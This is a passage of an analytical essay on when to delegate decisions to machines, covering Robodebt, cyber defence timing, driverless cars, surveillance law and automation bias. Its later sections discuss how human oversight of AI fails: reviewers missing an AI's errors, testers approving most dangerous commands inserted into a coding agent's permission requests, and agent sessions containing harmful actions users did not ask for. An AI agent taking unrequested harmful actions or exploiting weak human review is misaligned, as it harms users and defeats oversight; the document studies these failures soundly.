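v also depends on whose autonomy it measures. When the decision is about the user's own life, v is how much they value making the choice themselves. Someone might reasonably choose their own school or career, even if that takes longer and leads to more mistakes, and let software pick the cheapest electricity tariff. For tedious choices v may even be negative. When the decision is about somebody else, the reviewer gets the satisfaction of using their judgement, while the decision subject may value being heard by a person. A review can provide one without the other. Some people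 would also object to weighing v against savings. If managing people like data violates their dignity, as the European Group on Ethics holds, then they are owed a human decision, and no saving, however large, would justify withholding it.

### Whether adding a person improves the results

The formula assumes that a reviewer improves the decisions on balance. Experiments can test this by measuring how well people and the AI each do alone and how well they do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured all three. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and were selected from an initial pool of 5,126 papers. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation, where 0.2 is conventionally small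 and 0.5 medium.

People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If only accuracy mattered, an organisation would on average have done better to use just the person or just the machine, whichever was more accurate.

The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One team in the collection ran the same experiment on different tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task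 are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The average effect was a loss in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the average was positive (g = 0.19) but not reliably different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of sharing the work.

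These experiments are now old, and as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out, most of them used simple classifiers rather than modern language models. The review also describes a 2024 study by Goh and colleagues that used GPT-4, then a leading model. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors gained little from using a model that did much better than they did.

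The problem persists with more recent models. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on reasoning, facts, long documents and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The people's majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time, and the model's answer 68.9 percent. Choosing between the two answers based on confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3 percent. The gain was small because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions, and the researchers could not identify those questions from the model's confidence.

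Several of the same researchers worked on a second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which looked for tasks where people could contribute more. The tasks included judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe, and the researchers chose 3,957 items on which a screening model had scored below 70 percent. Committees of three people scored 62.5 percent without help, and Anthropic's Sonnet model scored 65.3 percent. The committees and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78 percent. No method the researchers tried came close to that. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings, and even the best method for choosing between the answers in each combination did slightly worse on average than the better source alone.

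Shi and colleagues also found that help from the AI can make people less useful as a check on it. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted committees were right 36.7 percent of the time, while committees that saw a model's three leading answers were right only 20.6 percent of the time. The assisted committees did better on items that Sonnet got right, so their total score barely changed. The researchers did not design this as a controlled test of assistance, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. But an employer who looked only at total accuracy would miss that reviewers were catching far fewer of the AI's errors.

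Other recent experiments are more encouraging and show that a person can add something even where the machine is stronger. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of question-answering teams, people working with AI partners answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and choosing the team's best AI for each question would have got about three quarters right. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) had people check the requirements for a default judgment, which a court may give against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The AI assistant alone outperformed unassisted people on every requirement, but people working with it generally did better than either alone and caught most of its mistakes.

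*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, offers a reason for the mixed results. It shows that the accuracy of a person's and an AI's combined judgment depends on how far their evidence overlaps and whether the person allows for the overlap. If two people read the same broken thermometer, their agreement is not evidence that the reading is right. A reviewer who overlooks the overlap may give the AI's answer too much weight, and a more capable AI can then make the combined judgment less accurate. Michigan's examiners had this problem when they worked from the same averaged wages as the computer. A reviewer who could telephone the employer would have had new evidence to contribute.

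### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case of a government removing human judgement to save money. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and aimed to save labour costs and recover more overpaid benefits, according to *Robodebt* (Clarke, Michael and Abbas, 2023). The legal magazine LSJ reports that the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week by late 2016. According to Information Age, full automation was meant to handle as many cases in a week as the department usually handled in a year.

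The scheme compared the income people had declared while on benefits with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figure covered the whole year. The system divided that figure evenly, as Michigan's did with quarterly wages, so people who had worked for only part of the year seemed to have hidden income while on benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on the method, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumed steady earnings throughout the year, which is unlikely for students and people without standard full-time hours.

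The department had previously needed evidence that a debt existed, but under the scheme anyone who disagreed with the result had to disprove it. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people might need payslips more than five years old. In the terms of the review formula, the government had shifted c, the cost of checking, to people with far less money and fewer records than the department, which made the scheme look much cheaper than it was.

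*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that the scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and that the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. A further settlement in 2025 brought the bill to about A$2.4 billion, part of which was debt the government cancelled before collecting it. The government had taken more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The original promise was to recover A$1.7 billion, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*.

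The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither gave accurate results nor complied with social security law. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The projected savings were illusory, and the Commission weighed them against the costs of running the scheme, trying to fix it, investigating it and settling the lawsuit. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Commission's report also identified the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm. The report's recommendations include a clear way for people affected by automated decisions to seek review, publication of the rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit them.

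Several scholars reply that bad rules and bad government caused the harm, and that automation was incidental. Graycar and Masters (2021), in *A failure of artificial intelligence*, call the bureaucratic process itself malign and believe its makers meant it to harm and stigmatise people on benefits, at least as a side effect. Nataliya Ilyushina, quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, compares the scheme to giving a job to an underqualified employee, and blames the people who misjudged what the machine could do. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) cites the Commission's account of a political culture in which the responsible minister was seen as a "welfare cop".

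Much of this is right. Averaging would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand. The government also had human oversight at the top. By the end of 2016, when the scheme faced heavy public criticism, the people in charge had formal authority and plenty of information, but they kept it going for almost three more years. Bringing back an official to apply the same averaging rule would probably have helped few recipients.

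But automation still contributed to the harm. At the old pace, the department would have needed about a year to reach as many people as it reached in a week, so critics and courts would have had far longer to stop the rule before it did most of its damage. Automation also changed which cases were worth pursuing. A department has a financial reason to drop cases with little evidence of a debt if each one takes A$100 of staff time. If a notice costs A$1, even very weak cases make money as long as a few recipients give up and pay.

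## The security argument for handing decisions over

When the aim is efficiency, an organisation can always decide that a human decision is worth the extra time and money. Security can leave less choice, because if an attack is over before anyone has read the alert, a person's approval comes too late to stop it. "Security" also covers two other reasons to delegate. People make dangerous mistakes that machines may avoid, and governments want machines to help them find dangerous people.

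### Attacks that are faster than people

Suppose defenders need time d to detect an attack, h for a person to decide on a response and a to carry it out, while the attacker needs time T to do serious damage. Approval by a person can protect only if

d + h + a < T.

Handing the decision to a machine helps only when there is enough time to detect a threat and respond to it, but not enough for a person to decide in between. If detection alone takes too long, removing the person makes no difference.

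Cyber defenders face this problem first when a software flaw becomes public, because they have to install a fix (a patch) before attackers use the flaw. In the third quarter of 2026, attacks began an average of three days after disclosure, and 71 percent began within a week, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 in Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. According to the Zero Day Clock, a tracker backed by many security companies, the average fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day*). Attackers move fastest when somebody has published code that demonstrates the flaw. They exploited 91 percent of such flaws within 48 hours, and one within 35 minutes, according to research by the security company CrowdStrike cited in Lagonsin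 (2026), *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*.

The trend is less uniform than these figures suggest. The Zero Day Clock counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used, so its average leaves out the many flaws that nobody attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), another company, VulnCheck, found that the timing of attacks was much the same in 2025 as in 2024, although the share of exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of disclosure rose from about 24 to 29 percent. In the cases that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, attacks began on average seven days before a patch existed, according to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*. When an attack begins before a patch exists, neither a person nor a machine can install the patch in time to prevent it.

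Human approval is also a small part of the delay in patching. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that half of the flaws attackers were known to be using remained unpatched after 87 days. If approval takes one of those days, automating it would still leave 86 days. The rest is presumably spent finding the affected machines, testing the patch and scheduling the downtime.

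The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded to the shrinking window by changing priorities and leaving people in charge. In June 2026 it gave federal agencies three days to fix their most dangerous flaws. Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026). CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA examined, only 1 percent of flaws fell into the urgent class, while 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA's Chris Butera said it rejected a 24-hour deadline because it wanted one that agencies could meet. Tod Beardsley, a former CISA official, doubts they can meet even the three-day deadline.

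The case for removing the person is stronger once an intruder is already inside a network. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first machine to others, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Suppose software needs two minutes to detect an intruder and one minute to isolate the infected machine. If the intruder takes the average 29 minutes, the person on duty has 26 minutes to approve the isolation, which is enough for someone who is awake and paying attention. Even the software would be too slow to stop the fastest intruder. Delegation helps stop intruders between these extremes, such as one who needs ten minutes to spread when the analyst needs fifteen to approve the isolation.

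Analysts may need that long because they have so much else to read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which security teams received 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 percent of them. Ten analysts on duty around the clock would have a little over three minutes for each alert.

Security chiefs at the RSAC 2026 security conference in March disagreed about whether to keep humans in the loop. IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products business, called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defences against attacks by AI agents. Emma Smith of Vodafone said that human approval was not a long-term solution for operations at scale, and Shaun Khalfan of PayPal said that the company had already dropped that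 approval in some cases where it had high confidence in the software. Erez Yalon of the security company Checkmarx argued that many organisations are not mature enough to let AI control their security. David Boda of Nationwide, a British building society, would not let an AI agent lead its defence today, but saw it as part of the job to make that possible later.

Randall Degges of the software company Snyk proposed settling such disagreements by logging every decision the AI makes, having a person judge whether they would have done the same, and removing the person as agreement approaches 100 percent. This is better than guessing, but the agreement rate gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a disastrous one. With 4,484 alerts a day, 99.9 percent agreement still leaves four or five disputed decisions, and one of them might shut down a payment system.

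### The cost of false alarms

An automatic defence usually works by cutting something off, such as an account, a laptop or a website. When the alarm is false, it cuts off a legitimate user. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, W the extra damage from waiting for a person when it is, and F the cost of an unnecessary cut-off. If the person would have judged the alarm correctly, acting automatically is worthwhile only when

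p × W > (1 − p) × F.

Mohsin and colleagues cite studies in which up to 99 percent of alerts are false. At that rate, acting automatically saves money only if waiting for a person to respond to a real attack would cost more than 99 times as much as a wrongful cut-off. If locking one employee out for an hour costs $100, the delay would have to cost more than $9,900, as it easily could if an intruder is copying a customer database. If stopping a hospital's records system costs $1 million, the delay would have to cost more than $99 million. It may therefore make sense to let software lock an account but not stop the records system, even if it is equally accurate in both cases.

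The formula treats each false alarm as a separate event, but a supplier's mistake can produce thousands at once. In April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been storing some users' login tokens by mistake. Cancelling the tokens triggered alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked, and Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, automatically locked people out across many organisations, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025). Administrators could restore access by marking each affected user as safe, but those users had not chosen the defence and could not switch it off themselves.

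Rushed security measures can cut users off from services even when people make the decisions. After researchers' AI systems helped find serious flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, CISA urged organisations in October 2026 to patch the flaws or go offline until they could. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* lists banks, airlines and government services among those affected. Having a person make the decision does little to help customers if that person has only hours to choose between two bad options.

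Defenders can avoid part of the conflict by deciding in advance. For example, a security chief can set the software to lock any account that starts copying the customer database at night, and have an analyst review the lock within 15 minutes. The software then acts at its own speed on a rule that a person chose and can withdraw, so the organisation keeps its meta-autonomy. Joe Slowik of Dataminr told a London conference in June 2026 that processes driven by a human in the loop could not keep up with attackers, but that people would still make decisions with AI assistance, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

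An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, which also applies the speed argument to weapons, raises the problem that any remaining review adds little protection unless the reviewer repeats the machine's work, in which case the machine saves little time. A reviewer can avoid this problem by gathering new evidence, as would have been possible in Michigan. For example, an analyst who phones the locked-out employee may learn that the night-time copying was a planned backup.

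### Driverless cars and human error

Human error is a reason to hand over decisions even when there is no attacker. People drive drunk, tired or distracted, and software does not, so handing over the driving may protect everyone on the road. The largest body of evidence comes from Waymo's taxis in several American cities. The table shows Waymo's own figures alongside those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund.

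| Comparison | Driverless miles | What it counts | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, five metropolitan areas, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with an injury | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Waymo, Phoenix only, to December 2025 | 68.6 million | Crashes with an injury | 0.58 | 1.98 |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Crashes a person would probably report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 |

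The first row amounts to 82 percent fewer injury crashes. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026), Waymo builds the human benchmark from police records in the areas where its cars operate. It adjusts them for location and type of road, leaves out motorways, and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The estimate for unreported crashes is a 32 percent correction, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Without it, the reduction would still be about three quarters.

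The comparison also hardly covers snow and does not fully adjust for the time of day. The size of the benefit varies by place. In the Phoenix figures given by *Data* (2026), a Tucson.com article, the human benchmark is roughly half the benchmark for all five areas. The IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 4 percent more often than human drivers in Austin, although across all areas they had 68 percent fewer crashes and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

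Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars that have costly sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars. They argue that much of the gap may come from automatic emergency braking, which cars with human drivers can have too. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, adds that totals can hide unusual failures. Both points matter more for a ban on human driving than for permission to run driverless taxis. A city can decide whether to allow the taxis by comparing them with its existing traffic, but to justify a ban it would need to compare them with sober drivers in modern cars.

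### The case for banning human driving

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017) that it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are more dangerous than human drivers, but that human driving should be illegal once the cars pose less risk to third parties. They reason that we would not allow a robot on the road if it drove as badly as a drunk person, and that compared with a good driverless car, every human driver would be like that robot.

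The argument depends on the risk to third parties, because drivers have more right to risk their own lives than other people's. Waymo reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 percent fewer involving cyclists. The law already applies an alcohol limit to people who would have driven home safely, since nobody can tell in advance who will make a fatal mistake. The same reasoning applies to careful drivers, who may object that an average doesn't justify forbidding them to drive.

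Whether a ban would reduce human autonomy depends on which part of autonomy we consider. Fossa (2022), in *Autonomy and Automation*, separates control over driving decisions from the freedom to travel in pursuit of a good life. Full automation removes the control but extends the freedom, above all for people whose disabilities prevent them from driving. It also lets people read or sleep while they travel. Shared control preserves control over driving but limits the freedom to travel, because someone who cannot drive cannot take over from a machine either. Fossa concludes that engineers can't choose which kind of car to build on the basis of autonomy alone.

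If a ban on human driving stopped drunk drivers from killing pedestrians, it would protect pedestrians' autonomy as well as their safety, because people who are killed can no longer make choices. However, this supports a ban only if milder measures, such as emergency braking and devices that stop drunk people from starting a car, would still leave many such deaths. A ban would also make the delegation hard to reverse. When Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites, travellers could use other cars. Under a ban, a fault shared by all driverless cars could leave them without a car to use.

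### What a driver's override protects

The European Union has chosen a milder measure. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The system finds the speed limit from road signs or a digital map and responds when the driver exceeds it. The manufacturer chooses whether it sounds a warning, vibrates, pushes back against the accelerator or slows the car. The driver can always go faster by pressing the pedal harder, and can switch the system off, but it comes back on when the car restarts.

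The override protects drivers against the machine's mistakes. A car that reads the 50 km/h sign on a slip road while travelling on the motorway should not be able to hold its driver to 50. The override also protects people in an emergency, and Fossa mentions a speed control that nobody could override even then as a possible threat to autonomy. Better maps would weaken the argument from mistakes, but drivers would still need the override in emergencies. It is hard to see the override as protecting a freedom to speed, since the speed limit applies with or without the device.

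Both reasons justify a few seconds of extra speed, but not turning the system off for an entire journey, unless it gives so many false warnings that it distracts the driver. The off switch mainly preserves drivers' ability to disobey the law and be held responsible afterwards. That has some value, because a law that people can break treats them as responsible for keeping it. But disobedience also puts pedestrians at risk. A regulator could remove the switch and keep the pedal override without taking away much that drivers have a right to.

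### Surveillance, border checks and watchlists

Automated surveillance rarely restricts the people who choose it. A police force or border agency delegates the search for dangerous people to software, an officer reviews what it finds, and everyone who walks past becomes a decision subject. Officers may also defer to the software. Weggemans (2025), in *Computer says no*, gives the example of airport officials warned by a computer about a "high-risk" passenger. They tend to be persuaded before hearing any reasons, because they assume that the system has data they lack and could provide good reasons if asked.

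This is particularly risky when the danger is rare, as Robbins (2021) points out in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*. Suppose one traveller in 100,000 is a threat, and a system catches 99 percent of the threats while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. Among ten million travellers, it finds 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand is right. An agency can defend using such a system to select travellers for two minutes of extra questions, but could hardly defend using it to stop every flagged traveller from boarding. Robbins would not let machines make judgments that need an explanation, such as whom to detain, and argues that the people a system is supposed to protect should help to legitimise its use.

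A defender of surveillance can reply that security is a condition of autonomy. A woman who avoids a park after dark because she fears an attack has lost an option, and cameras that made the park safe would restore it. Boro, Lucchini and Lagos (2025), in *Automating Autonomy*, accept that cities may install cameras to help people move about freely, but ask whose autonomy increases. Iranian authorities have used traffic cameras to punish women for driving without the required veil. In India, cameras meant to keep women safe have also served to enforce expectations about how they dress and where they go. The reply therefore holds only if a system gives options to the people it watches and keeps doing so after it is installed.

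### Necessity and proportionality

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, sets a test for such cases. A state may interfere with private life only under a law clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it, for an aim such as public safety or the prevention of crime, and only as far as is "necessary in a democratic society". To show necessity, the state must demonstrate a pressing social need, not just a benefit, and a proportionate response. British courts assess proportionality by asking four questions.

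1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a right?
2. Does the measure help to achieve it?
3. Could a less intrusive measure do the job without an unacceptable loss of effectiveness?
4. Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

The Court of Appeal in London applied the test to live facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). From 2017, the force placed cameras at public events and in shopping streets and compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If the software found a possible match, an officer looked at the two pictures before anyone approached the person. If there was no match, the software deleted the face data at once. The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces in 2017 and 2018, nearly all of people it did not suspect of anything. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected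 to two deployments, in a Cardiff shopping street and at a protest outside an arms fair.

The court found the use unlawful, mainly because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Having an officer check the matches fixed neither problem, because that officer had no part in setting the limits on how the system was used.

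The police won on proportionality. Finding wanted suspects is plainly an important aim, and the dispute on appeal was about the balance of benefits and harm. The judges considered the effect on Bridges negligible and held that scanning many other people did not give it more weight. The second and third questions depend more on evidence. A police force could answer them by counting the wanted people the cameras found that officers with photographs would have missed, and by testing whether a shorter watchlist of people suspected of serious crimes finds nearly as many.

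Refusing to add up small harms makes sense for a system that deletes each face scan immediately, since the police cannot use a million deleted scans to work out where anybody has been. It would not make sense for a network that kept the scans, because together they would record a person's movements for years, even though each one would be trivial. Deletion also does not help someone who stays away from a protest because there are cameras outside, and the cameras' data will not show that this person lost the option of going.

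## How well people supervise automated decisions

Many of the arrangements described so far have a person check the machine's decision, such as the officer who compares two faces before stopping a passer-by, or the analyst who approves the isolation of a laptop. These checks protect people only if the person doing them notices when the machine is wrong. Research on automation suggests that people often miss such errors, largely because of the nature of the job.

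### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers automate processes in industrial plants and aircraft because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave the operators with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Supervision weakens as the machine improves, because its errors become rare and the operator has little to look at. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from 1950, reports that even a highly motivated person can pay effective attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

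The operator also loses track of what the machine is doing. People who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm starts without that understanding, which later researchers call situation awareness, and must either act on very little information or spend time finding out more. The automatic system may also have hidden the fault. If a pump works harder to make up for a slow leak, the pressure stays steady until the pump reaches its limit, so the first sign of the leak appears late. Skills also fade without practice, which makes taking over even harder.

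Bainbridge's most serious objection is that a person asked to monitor a computer's decisions has been given an "impossible task". An organisation installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person does, and then asks a person to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors, and does so faster, the person cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to accept or reject them.

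That objection goes too far for some jobs, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could never draw up a national rail timetable can still spot two trains scheduled on the same stretch of track at once. The objection fully applies only where the monitor would have to repeat the computer's work with the same information, as Michigan's examiners did.

### Complacency and automation bias

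Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed and separated two problems. Complacency means checking an automatic system too little, which happens when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It produces errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, a fraud examiner can make the first kind of error by confirming a false finding, and the second by overlooking a real fraud because the software did not flag it.

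Parasuraman and Manzey traced complacency and automation bias largely to attention. They found both problems in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may not help. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. A nurse with six patients who double-checked every reading from a monitor that is right 999 times in 1,000 would neglect the patients. But a nurse who doesn't double-check every reading will probably miss the wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. As a machine improves, a reviewer may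 therefore catch a smaller share of its errors, as happens in Athey and colleagues' economic model, even if the reviewer is trying just as hard.

The effort of correcting a mistake also affects whether people correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, clinicians are more likely to defer to an AI's answer when it is harder to verify independently. If an approval screen takes one click to accept a decision but requires a written explanation to reject it, people will probably accept more decisions, whatever their quality.

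### How often people follow wrong advice

Estimates of automation bias vary widely. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced one of the highest. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

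Whether such advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist rates 70 percent of mammograms correctly without help. From the figures above, the radiologist's accuracy with help would be 79.7 − 59.9x percent, where x is the fraction of suggestions that are wrong. The system therefore improves the results as long as fewer than about 16 percent of its suggestions are wrong. In either case, the radiologist is a poor safeguard against the system's errors, because when a suggestion is wrong, the radiologist still rates the mammogram correctly only about one time in five.

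Other experiments found far less automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a rate of about 7 percent among pathologists who used an AI. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, although the number of cases was small. The AI improved the pathologists' performance overall, but they were reluctant to accept any suggestion, correct or not, that contradicted their first assessment.

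Much of the difference may come from when each group saw the suggestion. The pathologists had already formed an opinion before seeing it, whereas the radiologists apparently saw it while making their rating. People who see a number first tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same effect in an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made pretrial decisions about defendants. Seeing an algorithm's risk score did not make the participants more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

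Kahn and colleagues also had people answer before seeing any advice, and compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, wrong about half the time, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice against the picture, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. These percentages appear to count all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, so the share of wrong advice that people followed was probably about twice as high.

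The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the source of the advice was thoroughly tested (8.5 percent of trials) than when told it was still in testing (4.6 percent). For the public, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, which at West Point includes training with AI, may help people trust such systems to the right degree. If so, Parasuraman and Manzey were too pessimistic about training.

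However, the cadets' advantage may come from being better at the task, or from taking it more seriously, rather than from training about AI. In practice rounds with no time pressure, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified only 52 percent, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. A randomised trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* is less encouraging about training. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received ChatGPT suggestions with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received correct ones.

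People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which was more common than following wrong advice in both of Kahn and colleagues' groups. They mention the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. Outside the laboratory, people can also come to disregard advice gradually. A 2018 study by Stevenson, cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old practice. An overseer who ignores the machine may keep more real authority than one who accepts everything, but does not necessarily make better decisions.

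### Approval fatigue

An AI agent that writes software can delete files, change databases and send data elsewhere, so it usually asks its user before it acts. The AI company Anthropic sells such an agent, Claude Code, and the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to each request. Unlike Bainbridge's operators, these users have to respond every time, but the response can become as mechanical as writing numbers in a log.

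Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands. A separate AI classifier, which blocks actions it rates as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

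| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to an organisation considering using both the check and human approval. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. Requiring both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, and users would still have had to answer every request.

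The testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed level. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue within the session cannot be the main reason for the misses, because testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have arrived with a habit of approving requests, or may not have recognised the danger.

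They may also have cared less because the code was not theirs. A developer whose own customer database is at risk has more reason to read the request. Anthropic also has data from real work sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because users chose between the two modes themselves and an AI model graded the harm, but it makes it less likely that the artificial setting explains the whole result.

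Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells the agent, and a product that interrupts less is worth more to business customers. It reports that those who use the automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes. Independent researchers could repeat the experiment fairly easily, ideally with developers working on their own projects.

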